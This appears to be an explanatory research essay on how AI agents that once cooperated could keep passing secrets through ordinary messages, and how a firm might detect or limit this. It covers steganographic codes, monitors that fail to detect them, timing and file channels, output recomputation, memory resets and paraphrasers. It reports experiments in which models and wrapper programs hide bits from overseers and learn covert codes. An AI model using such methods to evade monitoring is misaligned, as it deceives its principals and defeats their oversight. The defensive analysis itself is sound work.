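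To show what this gap allows, the researchers constructed two senders. Each correctly reports one of 16 equally likely routes for a support ticket and adds one extra bit. The honest sender picks the extra bit at random, while the other copies it from a private bit. In both cases, the extra bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The distributions of routes, messages and receiver actions are identical for the two senders, so the auditor can't tell them apart, even with the true route of every ticket. But the honest sender's message reveals only the route, which is four bits of its private state, while the other's also reveals the private bit, for a total of five.

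The purchasing agent could do the same with a polite ending. Suppose each of its messages assigns one of 16 delivery slots and ends with "Thanks" or "Regards". An honest agent picks the ending at random. A leaking agent writes "Thanks" when the firm will bid in the next tender and "Regards" when it won't. If the firm bids in half of all tenders, without any pattern, an outside auditor who reads only the mail can't tell the two agents apart.

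More generally, write $S$ for the private state, $Z$ for the message, $\mu$ for the distribution of private states and $\beta(z)$ for the distribution of messages. The mutual information compatible with the audit can have any value in the interval

$$0 \le I(S;Z) \le G(\mu,\beta),$$

where $G$ is the largest value that any coupling of the two distributions reaches. The audit fixes the interval but doesn't narrow it. If the auditor also knows how messages depend on the facts the task requires, the minimum rises to what the task itself reveals, and the interval in the example runs from four to five bits. It shrinks to a point only if, for every version of the task, the task determines either the remaining private facts or the message. In other words, the auditor can exclude a leak only if the agent has nothing left to reveal or no freedom in what it writes.

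Longer observation helps if the sender preserves the distribution of single messages but not of the whole correspondence. For example, an honest agent might choose the endings of two messages independently, while a leaking agent makes them equal because both depend on the same unchanged fact. Each ending looks normal by itself, but comparing the two can expose the leak. Repeatedly signaling a fact that persists for weeks is therefore risky. However, Pandey and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a sender can reveal the fact in one round, behave honestly in the others and leave the distribution of the whole correspondence unchanged.

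Considering several rounds together can also increase the possible leak per round. If the private bit is fair and the honest sender uses two messages with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, the maximum leak for one round is 0.459 bits. For two independent rounds it is 1.099 bits, more than twice as much, and it rises to 1.394 bits if the sender knows both private bits before writing. A firm therefore can't calculate the limit for 40 messages by multiplying the limit for one message by 40.

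### What the firm knows that the auditor doesn't

The purchasing firm has an advantage over this auditor because it knows its own plans. In the two-sender example, an auditor who learns the private bit behind a single message can identify the sender three times out of four, if both senders were equally likely beforehand. With ten such pairs, an honest agent's endings match all ten private bits only once in 1,024 cases. So the firm should record what it told its agent and when, as well as what the agent wrote.

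That record is less useful if the firm doesn't know which fact the agent is leaking. The firm can compare the mail with its highest price and its tender plans. But the agent may also hold its own conclusions about a supplier, or remember a promise from its time in the coalition, and the firm has no list of these. The firm must then guess which feature of the text reveals the fact. If it tests enough facts against enough features, some pairs will match by chance.

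A shared key removes the advantage the firm gets from knowing its own secrets. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case, a sender that uses a fresh secret bit with every message can leave even the relation between private facts and messages unchanged. The partner recovers the fact by combining the message with the key, while an auditor with complete records of private facts, messages and actions detects nothing. This is a good reason to delete the old keys despite Vaikuntanathan and Zamir's result. If the agent can't establish a new key, the firm's knowledge of its own secrets becomes useful again.

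### The routing experiment

Pandey and colleagues tested whether a language model's ordinary messages leave enough room for such a leak. They used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model with public weights. They gave it 64 invented incident records, four for each of 16 routes, and asked it to state the fault domain and severity and add a short summary. The records also contained administrative details, which the model was told not to mention. One bit of these details was the secret. A simple program read the domain and severity and sent the incident to the corresponding team.

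The leak came from a program around the model, which generated up to 16 ordinary answers and sent one whose text matched the private bit under a public rule. Every message was therefore something the honest model had written. A reader who knew the rule recovered the bit in all 8,192 test rounds with 16 candidates, and 87% of the time with two. The receiver routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% when the sender was honest, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

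The researchers then built a sender that also preserves the distribution of messages for each route. It revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds. They tested the same monitors against both senders:

| Monitor | Messages per score | AUROC, selecting sender | AUROC, distribution-preserving sender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Improbability of the text | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
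| Knows the selection rule | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the selection rule | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Knows the code and the private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The three general monitors did no better than guessing against either sender. Every candidate was a normal answer, so none stood out. How improbable a text is is therefore an unreliable sign of secret communication, although it worked well for one of Dimgba and Williams's codes.

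The monitor that knew the selection rule did better because the honest model wasn't fully discreet. Despite its instructions, it stated at least one administrative value in 18.8% of its messages. Choosing among such messages shifts how often certain wordings appear. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case with $k$ candidates, the shift equals $1-2^{-k}$ times the dependence of honest messages on the private bit. Using only the honest messages, they calculated that no monitor could exceed an AUROC of 0.671 on a single message. Their monitor reached 0.645. If the honest model had kept the secret perfectly, selection would have caused no shift. So telling a model to be discreet, as any sensible principal would, also makes this kind of leak harder to detect.

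Although the monitor's AUROC was 0.972 with 16 messages, at the threshold the researchers had set in advance it caught only 36 of 64 collections from the selecting sender and falsely flagged one of 64 honest ones. The purchasing agent sends 16 messages in two working days, but it could have sent a ten-bit price in ten messages, before the monitor had all 16. The monitor also had more information than a real one would, because it had been given the rule and could calculate how probable each text was under each of the 64 records.

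The distribution-preserving sender removed even this signal. As the theory predicts, only the monitor with access to both the code and the private bit still detected the sender. The researchers added this sender after the main experiment, using the existing candidates, and they tested one small model on an artificial task. The experiment is best read as a check that ordinary text has enough variety for the theorems to matter, not as a measure of how often agents leak.

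### Why patience works against a careless sender

A sender that doesn't match the cover distribution perfectly faces a different limit, which Ker summarises as the square-root law. The amount it can hide safely grows only with the square root of the space available, so if the firm's agent writes four times as many messages, it can safely hide only twice as much.

The simplest version of the law comes from counting. In the code from the previous section, an honest agent writes "window" instead of "slot" with probability $p = 0.2$, while a message with a hidden bit contains "window" with probability $q = 0.5$. If $m$ out of $n$ messages contain a hidden bit, the expected surplus is $m(q-p)$. The normal fluctuation in the count has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. The surplus, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

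$$z = \frac{m(q-p)}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}} = 0.75\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt{n}$, the monitor can eventually detect the surplus with as much confidence as it wants. If $m$ grows more slowly, the surplus becomes too small relative to the noise to detect, and Ker proves that no other test can detect it under the same assumptions.

For the agent that sends a ten-bit price every week, this gives 1.2 standard deviations after one week and 8.6 after a year.

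To stay hidden, the agent has to send less. If it never lets the surplus exceed one standard deviation, a firm that accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would catch it only about 9% of the time. The table compares how much such an agent can hide with the most a perfect sender could hide in the same choice of word. For perfect senders, *Provably Secure Universal Steganographic Systems* presents a method whose rate approaches the entropy of the cover text, which is 0.72 bits for this choice.

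| Period | Messages | Imperfect sender, bits | Perfect sender, bits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One week | 40 | 8 | 29 |
| One year | 2,080 | 61 | 1,502 |
| Four years | 8,320 | 122 | 6,006 |

The imperfect sender can transmit about six prices in the first year and six more over the next three, with only 16 bits in the fourth year. Keeping records for a long time therefore either exposes it or forces it to send almost nothing. The perfect sender can continue at the same rate forever, because its messages add nothing to the evidence.

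An agent can do harm even if it can secretly send very little. Schroeder de Witt argues that capable agents will use whatever capacity remains to send the most damaging fact, which may take one bit. One bit is enough to reveal whether a firm will bid in a tender, so an agent limited to 16 bits a year could still reveal whether its firm will bid in each of the 16 largest tenders.

The law has empirical support, mostly from images. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested four detection methods on covers and hidden messages of various sizes, and their results agreed closely with the law. Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended the proof to covers in which each element depends on the one before it, which is a little closer to language. Ker still describes the law as a robust rule of thumb in *The square root law of steganography* (2017). Applying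 it to agents' messages is an extrapolation, and the exact figures in the table depend on the invented code.

The firm's most fragile assumption is that it knows $p$. Suppose an honest agent writes "window" 21% of the time, but the firm believes it is 20%. After one year, the agent has a surplus of 21, slightly more than one standard deviation. After four years, the surplus is 83, or 2.3 standard deviations, and the firm is close to accusing an honest agent. Long observation magnifies errors in the baseline just as it magnifies a real signal, so the firm should measure the baseline again whenever the agent's model or work changes.

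The monitor also has to decide how to combine the evidence from many messages without knowing which of them contain anything. The agent can concentrate its secret in a few messages or spread it over all of them, and the best way to search depends on that choice. In 2010, Ker knew of no good general strategy for the monitor. But the sender also has a difficulty, because its partner must know where to look. Ker notes that the square-root law holds only if the two share a key whose length grows at least in proportion to the hidden message. If former partners kept only a short key, the amount they could safely hide could eventually fall below the law's limit, at least against a monitor with enough computing power to try every possible key.

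### How real agents differ from ideal senders

The impossibility theorems assume a monitor that knows exactly how an agent's outputs should be distributed. Real monitors know less. Schroeder de Witt points out that training can settle on any of several equally good conventions, so an outsider that can't repeat the training generally can't verify that distribution. The theorems still apply, because a monitor can't use a rough estimate to detect a sender it couldn't detect with exact knowledge.

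It is much less certain that a separated agent could be the kind of sender the theorems describe. The selection in the routing experiment requires control over how the agent produces and sends its answers. Pandey and colleagues say an attacker could get this control by, for example, compromising the runtime, the software that operates the model. If the firm operates this software itself, it can check that the first finished answer is the one sent, and compare how much text the model generates with how much it sends. The distribution-preserving sender needed about two drafts per message, so the discarded drafts would show up in the logs. These checks offer less protection if the agent normally writes several drafts in its own notes, or can run programs that do so. Schroeder de Witt expects tool use especially to make covert channels easier to build.

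Methods that use the model's exact probabilities also require the agent to have access to them, which a provider may not offer for a rented model. In some of these methods, the partner decodes the message by recalculating the probabilities, so it needs the same model and the same preceding text. After separation, the purchasing agent has new instructions that the other five haven't seen, so their calculations would probably differ from its own. A firm can make this more likely by changing the agent's instructions regularly and keeping them secret. Methods in which the partner only applies a rule to the finished text, as in the routing experiment, don't have this weakness.

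Models are still far from perfect at hiding messages when researchers simply ask them to. In the tests by Tailor and colleagues, some codes made the writing conspicuously awkward. A low score from a judge doesn't show that the agent has reached Cachin's limit, because the limit applies to the best possible test. An agent only has to get past the test that its principal actually uses, and the pairs in the experiment by Dineen and colleagues did that with no special software.

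All these theorems also assume that the monitor only reads messages. If the firm changes a message before it leaves, they don't guarantee that the partner can still recover the secret. Pandey and colleagues prove, for instance, that a program that reduces every message to a fixed format limits how much can leak, even when the sender shares a key with its partner.

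## Restricting what the agent can send

A principal that can't detect hidden messages can still limit how much information they carry. If the agent may only answer yes or no, each answer carries at most one bit, whatever key or convention the agent shares with its former partners. The principal therefore doesn't need to know the code or whether one exists. It must still identify every route by which the agent can reach those partners, and it loses any useful information the agent can no longer give.

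### The confinement problem

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Lampson asked how a customer can use somebody else's program without the program passing the customer's data to its owner. If the program does poor work, the wrong results are evidence of it, but a leak usually leaves no evidence.

The owner has to receive a bill, and the exact amount can contain a secret. If any bill from $100.00 to $110.23 would look reasonable, a program that writes its own bill can choose among 1,024 amounts, enough to reveal a ten-bit price. If it may charge only whole dollars, it has 11 choices and can reveal about 3.5 bits. For the bill to leak no information, the customer has to calculate it from published terms, and the owner may only accept or refuse the job. Lampson compared this with the purchase orders that industrial firms use. He used the term masking for the general rule that the customer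 determines everything the program puts into a channel that outsiders can observe.

Masking fails when the customer can tell that a bill is roughly plausible but couldn't have calculated it. Schroeder de Witt points out that the customer's only remaining guarantee is then that the leak can't exceed the capacity of one message times the number of messages. The purchasing firm has the same problem whenever its agent writes something that an employee finds sensible but would have worded differently.

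### The agent's routes to its former partners

Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. The list below is therefore a starting point for the purchasing firm. The message board that OpenAI's agents used in July shows why the list may be incomplete.

| Route | Possible signal | How to close or narrow it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
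| Text | The wording of a delivery message | Let a program write it, or fix the format | Every message, with the facts behind it |
| Timing | The minute at which a message leaves | Send all mail at fixed hours | When the agent finished each message |
| Tool calls | Which of a partner's web pages the agent opens | Block the partners' sites, or fetch pages on a schedule | Every call and its arguments |
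| Files | The name or size of a file in a shared folder | Give the agent copies and no right to write | Every change |
| Public posts | The phrasing of a review | Forbid posting, or let an employee write | Every post |
| Third parties | The quantity in an order to a common supplier | Round quantities to full truckloads | Every order, with the stock level at the time |

Timing channels transmit information by when something happens rather than by what happens (Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). If the agent can choose the minute at which a message leaves during an eight-hour day, it has 480 choices, or almost nine bits. If a program sends the finished mail only at noon and at five o'clock, the agent has at most two choices, or one bit. The drawback is that urgent news may wait for hours.

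An agent with no permission to write can still send signals through files and tools. In Lampson's example, a system prevents two programs from using the same file at once. Each program can tell when the other has the file open, so one can signal the other by opening and closing it. The warehouse's booking system may have the same weakness, because all five partners can see a slot disappear and return when the agent reserves and releases it. The firm can avoid this by giving the agent a copy of the timetable and having a program make only the final booking.

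Routes through third parties are the hardest to close. Under Lampson's rule of transitivity, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The firm can't confine a supplier, so if a supplier also serves the other five, the firm should treat any order to it as a message that they might read.

A simpler solution for some secrets is to keep them from the agent. An agent that never learns the firm's highest price can't reveal it. The firm could have one agent negotiate with suppliers and another, without access to prices, book the warehouse. This fails if the negotiating agent can send the booking agent instructions in free text. It also doesn't protect facts that the booking agent needs, such as how much the firm is about to receive.

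### Reducing a message to a decision

The strictest way to limit text is to send only the decision the receiver needs. Pandey and colleagues tested this in their routing experiment, where a program around a language model leaked one private bit with every incident report. They placed another program between the sender and the receiver. It read the fault domain and severity exactly as the receiver would, discarded everything else, and sent one of 16 standard texts, or "REJECT" if it found no valid route. The receiver made the same decision as before in all 57,344 comparisons, even when that decision was wrong. The rule that had recovered every private bit from the original text was now right 49.95% of the time.

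That result covers only one decoding rule, but Pandey and colleagues also prove a bound for all of them. Let $R$ be the correct route, $C$ the standard text, and $\varepsilon$ the routing-error rate, meaning the share of messages in which $C$ is not the text for $R$. If the private bit $B$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 on every route, then

$$I(B;C\mid R) \le 2\varepsilon.$$

The error rate on the test distribution was 1.40%, so a message revealed at most 0.028 bits about $B$ beyond what the route revealed. No partner could have guessed the bit correctly more than 51.4% of the time.

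The bound holds because a correct message is the same for both values of the bit. If an incident belongs on route 7, an agent that routes it correctly sends the text for route 7 whether $B$ is 0 or 1. It can signal the bit only by sending a wrong route, or by avoiding a mistake it would otherwise have made. Even with a shared key, the partner can't distinguish two identical texts. To leak more, the agent has to make more mistakes, which the firm can count.

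With so few messages, estimating the error rate takes a while. After 40 messages without a mistake, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 7.2%. It takes 213 messages without a mistake, or more than five weeks, to conclude that the rate is below 1.4%.

### From one message to a week

Multiplying 0.028 bits by 40 messages gives a limit of 1.12 bits a week, which is too high to rule out leaking a lasting secret such as whether the firm will bid next month, because that secret contains only one bit. The proof also assumes that the partner considers both answers equally likely before it reads each message, which may not be true after the first message. Suppose the agent makes one deliberate mistake in a week's 40 messages if the firm will bid, and none if it won't. A partner that recognises the mistake learns the whole secret, yet if both answers are equally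 likely, the agent's average error rate is 1.25%, which is below the 1.40% in the experiment.

Pandey and colleagues prove another bound that can be added up. It covers all private facts $N$ that the route doesn't require:

$$I(N;C\mid R) \le h_2(\varepsilon) + \varepsilon\log_2(K-1).$$

Here $K$ is the number of standard texts, 17 including "REJECT", and $h_2(\varepsilon)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the message is wrong. The rest of the sum is the uncertainty about which wrong text the agent chose. In the experiment, the sum is 0.163 bits.

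The total uncertainty about a week's 40 messages is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties about each one, even if the agent remembers what it sent before. A week of messages with the same average error rate can therefore reveal at most about 6.5 bits. Pandey and colleagues prove the bound for a single round, and its extension to a week is an inference. A ten-bit price can't be sent reliably within that limit, but the bound no longer rules this out after two weeks.

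These figures are this small only if each message has a correct answer. If the agent is free to choose among 16 delivery slots, no choice is a mistake, so the only limit is the number of possible texts. Each message can then contain $\log_2 17 \approx 4.1$ bits, and a week of messages about 164 bits, enough for 16 prices. This is about a thousandth of the 160,000 bits in a week of free text. To get down to 6.5 bits, the firm would have to choose the slots by a rule, such as the earliest free slot that fits the truck. This rule applies Lampson's masking to delivery slots instead of bills.

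### What fixed formats cost

The receiver in the routing experiment lost nothing because it had never used the free-text summary. Pandey and colleagues exclude receivers that need free text and do not measure what such a receiver would lose.

Under these limits, the purchasing firm's agent could no longer explain that a pallet is leaking, ask two partners to swap slots, or offer to share the cost of a late unloading. The firm could add codes for the most common cases, but each addition gives the agent more to choose from. A field with eight possible reasons for a delay adds up to three bits per message, or 120 bits a week. The loss would be even greater in negotiation, which consists largely of offers and reasons. If the firm reduces an offer to a single number, the exact number can still contain a secret, like Lampson's bill.

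A reasonable compromise is to use standard texts for routine bookings and have an employee write the exceptions. The employee should write from the facts, because approving the agent's draft would let through any coded message that looks like normal text. If there are too many exceptions, the firm can have a trusted model reword the agent's drafts, though this restricts the agent less.

### Recomputing the output from a committed seed

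The program in the routing experiment could leak because it could choose among several drafts. A firm can restrict this choice without restricting the format if it can recompute what the model should have written. After a language model calculates the probabilities for the next token, a program called a sampler picks a token using random numbers generated from a seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers. If the firm commits to a seed before the model receives the task, only one text should result, so a tampered host or sampler can't send a more useful draft without risking detection.

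*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops such a check against a larger theft, in which a compromised server smuggles out the model's weights inside its answers. A gateway logs every input, output and seed, and a separate trusted server recomputes a random sample. The trusted server processes the finished text in one pass, calculates the probabilities at every position, and checks whether the seed would have produced the token that was sent. This is usually three to ten times as fast as generating the text again, and with 40 messages a week the purchasing firm could check them all. According to *DiFR* (2025), the specification to check against includes the seed, weights, numerical precision and sampling settings, so the comparison may also expose a host that has switched models.

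The comparison is never quite exact. Computers round numbers, and the order in which a server adds them depends partly on how busy it is, so repeating a computation sometimes produces a different token even without tampering. Rinberg and colleagues found that this noise left about 2% of tokens undetermined. They then assumed an attacker that exploits every token the check would accept. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with public weights, the check would limit this attacker to less than 0.5% of the traffic, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take more than 200 days instead of one. But if the same share applied to the purchasing agent's mail, the agent could still send 800 bits a week in secret, enough for 80 prices.

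A monitor can do better by combining evidence from many messages. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest responses, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch. Their monitor therefore gives separate attention to mismatches that rounding rarely explains. From honest responses it calculates an upper limit $q$ on how often such a mismatch should occur. It starts with an evidence score of 1, and after each response multiplies the score by

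$$1+\lambda(A-q),$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't. The monitor sets the weight $\lambda$ using earlier responses only. With $q=0.1$ and $\lambda=5$, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 5.5 and any other response halves it.

As long as the host is honest, the score doesn't grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most one in 200. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues average seven such scores for different kinds of mismatch and raise an alarm at 200. Allowing for errors in measuring $q$, the false-alarm risk is at most 1% over the monitor's whole lifetime, instead of 1% for every message. The guarantee applies only while the model, the software and the mix of tasks stay the same, so the firm would have to calibrate the monitor after the agent receives its new instructions.

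In tests on four models, the monitor caught every simulated attack by a host that didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses and with no false alarms. A simpler alarm that reacted to any single token classified as dangerous missed all these attacks and flagged every honest sequence. Results were less consistent when the host knew the seed and deviated rarely. On Qwen3-32B, the monitor caught every attack that leaked about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 responses. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 responses, even at 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, the purchasing agent's host could leak about three bits in a 500-byte message of roughly 100 tokens, and a ten-bit price in four messages. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that limiting leaks to such rates may slow the theft of weights but doesn't protect small secrets.

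Withholding the seed from the host helps. Rinberg and colleagues describe a setup where the server must commit to each token before it receives the randomness for the next. Their guarantees also require complete logs, an uncompromised verification server, and no other channels, such as timing. A firm that rents its model usually doesn't have the weights, so only the provider can do the check.

Even a perfect match shows only that the message came from the model, so recomputing the output restricts the host and the sampler but not the model itself. If the agent's weights contain a convention from the coalition, the trusted server loads the same weights and reproduces the same coded message. The same happens if the key is in the agent's notes, because the notes are part of the input. An agent that writes several drafts in its own reasoning and picks one also passes. Rinberg and colleagues state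 that their method offers no defence when a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour, and a code in the weights seems to be a similar case.

### What each reset removes

The firm can restrict the model itself by changing what the agent knows. It can issue new passwords and keys, erase the agent's memory, or restore a copy it saved before the coalition.

Lampson required a confined program to keep nothing from one call to the next, because a program with a memory can collect data and hold it until its owner asks for it. Erasing the agent's memory once doesn't meet this requirement, since the agent starts collecting again with its next task. The firm would have to clear the agent's history before every booking and supply the necessary facts from its own records.

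An old copy also restores the old weights, which only helps if training during the coalition changed them. If the agent ran on an unmodified rented model, restoring the old copy removes no more than erasing the agent's memory does. The copy must also predate the agents' first contact, which may have come before the coalition officially began. The firm loses everything the agent has learned since the copy was made.

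None of these resets affects what the former partners have kept or prevents the agents from developing a new code. Resets should therefore work better when combined with a fixed format, which leaves little room for a new code. The entries below are inferences, not experimental results.

| What the agent shares with its former partners | New passwords and keys | Erased memory | Copy from before the coalition |
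|---|---|---|---|
| Access to official accounts | Removed | May remain | May remain |
| A secret key in the agent's notes | Remains | Removed if no copy survives | Removed if no copy survives |
| Memories of joint events | Remain | Removed | Removed |
| A convention stored in saved histories | Remains | Weakened; partners may still read some signals | Weakened; partners may still read some signals |
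| A convention trained into the weights during the coalition | Remains | Remains | Removed |
| The same underlying model | Remains | Remains | Remains, unless the copy uses another model |
| Common knowledge of the world | Remains | Remains | Remains |

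## Rewording messages to break a code

Some messages, such as a request to swap slots or an explanation of a delay, don't fit a fixed format. The firm can let its agent write these freely, then pass them through a paraphraser, a trusted model that rewords a message but keeps its meaning. Suppose the agent writes "We'd like the ten o'clock window on Tuesday. Regards", where "window" and "Regards" each stand for one hidden bit. The paraphraser sends "Could we have the slot at ten on Tuesday? Thanks". The partner now reads two bits that the paraphraser happened to pick, so they reveal nothing about the firm's plans. But the paraphraser has to keep the day and time, because the warehouse needs them. If the agent chose Tuesday to signal that the firm will bid, the partner still receives that signal.

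The firm can use a paraphraser to block a possible code or to test for one. To block a code, the paraphraser rewords every message in both directions, and the firm doesn't need to know whether there was a code. The rewording can remove other information too, as long as the business can tolerate the loss. To test for a code, the paraphraser rewords only some messages, and the firm checks whether the agent and its former partners then coordinate less well. This rewording should change nothing except the code, since otherwise the firm can't tell why coordination suffered. A firm that wants to do both should run the test first, because once every message is reworded, there are no unaltered messages left for comparison.

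### Three bits per kilobyte

*Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) gives an early estimate of how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. The paper is mainly about models that hide steps of their own reasoning, but its setup also fits two agents communicating in secret. One program hides a random string of bits in the answer to an ordinary question, a paraphraser rewords the answer, and another program tries to read the bits. Roger and Greenblatt built six hiding methods and tested them on 256 general requests and 254 mathematics questions.

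In most of the experiments, GPT-4 wrote the answers and the older GPT-3.5 reworded them. The researchers wanted a weaker paraphraser because one that can read a hidden message might also preserve it. The plain version was given only the answer, while a context-aware version was also given the question and kept only what helped to answer it. After rewording, almost every method of hiding a message carried less than two bits per answer (about three bits per kilobyte), and only the methods that damaged the answers most still carried more than one bit.

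At that rate, the purchasing agent's 20 kilobytes a week could still carry about 60 hidden bits. That is enough to send six prices, and the signal "hold your price" needs only one bit.

The 60 bits are also an average, which can hide an occasional complete success. Roger and Greenblatt measured the share $f$ of cases in which the decoder recovered a whole string of $n$ bits, and assumed that every other string came out completely scrambled. The capacity is then

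$$C = n - (1-f)\log_2(2^n-1) - h_2(f),$$

where $h_2(f)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a string survives. If a ten-bit price survives rewording one time in ten, the formula gives only 0.53 bits per message. But an agent that repeats the price in all 40 messages would get it through about four times a week, and a value that turns up four times among random ones is easy to pick out.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. The hiding programs could use long computations and shared settings that might not be available to two language models, but an advanced model might exploit regularities of language that no researcher thought of. Roger and Greenblatt also left out codes that exploit the blind spots of one particular paraphraser, reasoning that a defender could retrain it in response. However, a separated agent whose messages pass through the same paraphraser for months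 has time to find such blind spots.

### The choice of what to say

For a perfect paraphraser, Motwani and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every code. They describe writing as two steps. In situation $x$, the agent first draws a meaning $\phi$ from a distribution $h(x)$, and then draws words that express it. An ideal paraphraser keeps the meaning and draws new words. The agent's own words no longer affect what the partner reads, so the hidden information per message can't exceed the entropy of the choice of meaning,

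$$H(h(x)) = -\sum_{\phi} p(\phi)\log_2 p(\phi).$$

If the purchasing agent could equally well ask for any of 16 delivery slots, the choice of slot has an entropy of four bits. Choosing among four equally plausible remarks would add two more, for a total of six bits per message and 240 a week, four times the estimate of 60. The two figures are compatible because 60 bits is what certain codes got through a real paraphraser, while 240 is the most any code could get through a perfect one. Motwani and colleagues doubt that any code reaches this limit in practice, partly because the same words can have several meanings. But the limit assumes that no information gets through in the wording, and with a real paraphraser some may.

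The firm could try to remove these bits too by changing what the agent says. Moving the delivery from ten o'clock to eleven would destroy a signal in the hour, but it would also ruin the booking and leave the agent's records different from the partner's. To change a choice safely, the paraphraser would need information about why the agent made it. Motwani and colleagues point out that the reason may be an event that the monitor can't observe. For example, the paraphraser can't verify the agent's report that a forklift has broken down.

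A context-aware paraphraser can do part of this job by leaving out remarks the booking doesn't need. In the example, this removes two of the six bits. The other four remain until the firm chooses the slots by a rule, as it would with a fixed format.

### Codes that develop behind a paraphraser

The agents may also adapt to the rewording. *Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) showed that training can produce codes that nobody asked for. A bias in the labels of a dataset made it advantageous for one model to pass sensitive demographic information to another while an overseer watched the messages. The models came to do this covertly, both when the researchers adjusted their weights and when they kept the weights fixed and let the models improve from earlier attempts. Mathew and colleagues report that this also happened when they added a paraphraser.

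The researchers then searched for codes that would survive both an overseer and a paraphraser in question-answering and coding tasks. Rewording made longer hidden messages less effective, though not reliably, and the context-aware paraphraser worked much better than the plain one. But the overseer and paraphraser together could not reliably stop a one-bit message, such as whether the purchasing firm will bid.

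The search gave the agents more help than former partners would normally have, because a single learner saw the results and gave the same improved strategy to sender and receiver. The coalition's workspace could have served as such a coordinator, but only while it lasted. In some settings, nothing measured how well the pair did its official task, so the pair could settle on a strategy that did the task badly. An agent whose bookings somebody checks would have less freedom to do that.

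If the firm installs its paraphraser only after the separation, the former partners can't have adapted their code to it. Results from Dineen and colleagues suggest that this makes a large difference. When they reworded the final messages of ten pairs of agents that had already learned to communicate a confidential finding, the share of findings the receiver recovered fell from 98.8% to 45%, compared with 25% for guessing. They also reworded the messages of three new pairs from the first exchange. After 20 rounds, these pairs were behind comparison pairs without rewording, but after 60 rounds they recovered 75%, 87.5% and 87.5% of the findings, while the comparison pairs recovered all of them. The agents didn't know that anything was changing their messages.

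These pairs had not separated, and they learned after every round whether they had succeeded. If the result applies to former partners, a new paraphraser should disrupt an old code immediately, then lose some of its effect as the agents learn to communicate through it. Replacing the paraphraser every few weeks might force them to adapt all over again, but the experiment doesn't test that.

### Testing for a code by rewording

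Tests that use rewording have been tried mainly on models' written reasoning. According to Anwar and colleagues, Anthropic collects the reasoning of a model it has trained, rewords it, and trains one copy of the base model on the original text and another on the reworded text. If the copy trained on the original does better, the original may have contained something useful that the rewording removed.

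Anwar and colleagues examined whether rewording removes codes and keeps the meaning, as this test assumes. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and, in a separate step, to decide on each application from its summary. The correct decision always depended on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, which the summaries did not state openly. The finances alone gave the right answer only about 70% of the time. The researchers planted a different code for nationality in each of six versions of the model, and every version decided all the cases correctly.

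They then had a paraphraser reword 1,000 summaries per code in two ways. The gentle instruction was to keep all details, while the aggressive one was to disrupt formatting, word choice and sentence structure. For each code and instruction, a language model also checked whether the facts were preserved in 100 pairs of original and reworded summaries.

| Location of the code | Correct decisions, gentle | Correct decisions, aggressive | Facts intact, gentle | Facts intact, aggressive |
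|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Formatting, first code | 100% | 61% | 98% | 88% |
| Formatting, second code | 96% | 74% | 96% | 88% |
| Word choice | 84% | 38% | 95% | 76% |
| Sentence structure | 50% | 52% | 100% | 84% |
| Content, first code | 100% | 95% | 97% | 81% |
| Content, second code | 100% | 100% | 94% | 86% |

Gentle rewording fully removed only the code in the sentence structure. Aggressive rewording disrupted all four codes that relied on form or wording but barely affected the two that relied on content, as expected from the theorem about meaning. If the purchasing firm rewords its agent's mail and coordination continues as before, there may be no code, or the code may be in what the agent chooses to mention.

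A fall in performance after rewording is also ambiguous, because rewording can damage the facts, and readers will then make worse decisions even if nobody hid anything. Aggressive rewording damaged the facts in 16% of the summaries. It replaced exact amounts with vague ones, changed "12 years" to "a decade and a half", and in one example changed annual expenses to monthly ones. When the code was in the word choice, the model scored 38% after the rewording, worse than guessing, so the rewording must have misled it as well as removed the code.

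Anwar and colleagues caution that they planted clean codes by training on explicit examples. A code that develops without such training may be noisier and easier to break. Loan summaries also give a writer many choices about what to include, probably more than most messages about pallets do.

### Lost meaning or a broken code

To tell the two explanations apart, the firm should put messages without a code through the same paraphraser. Their fall in performance shows how much damage the rewording does by itself, and the firm can subtract it:

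$$\text{effect of the code} \approx \text{fall in suspect messages} - \text{fall in clean messages}.$$

Anwar and colleagues ran this control with 2,000 clean summaries and a model that had never learned a code. Aggressive rewording lowered its share of correct decisions from 69% to 66%. With the first formatting code, the share had fallen from 100% to 61%, so lost meaning would account for about three of those 39 points and the broken code for the other 36. This split is rough because the two models were trained differently and might not react to damaged facts in the same way.

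The small average effect also combines a slight gain with a larger loss. Correct acceptances of clean applications rose from 71% to 74%, while correct rejections fell from 67% to 59%, because vague wording tended to remove the figures that counted against an applicant. The firm should therefore check separately how rewording affects each kind of decision, such as bidding and staying out.

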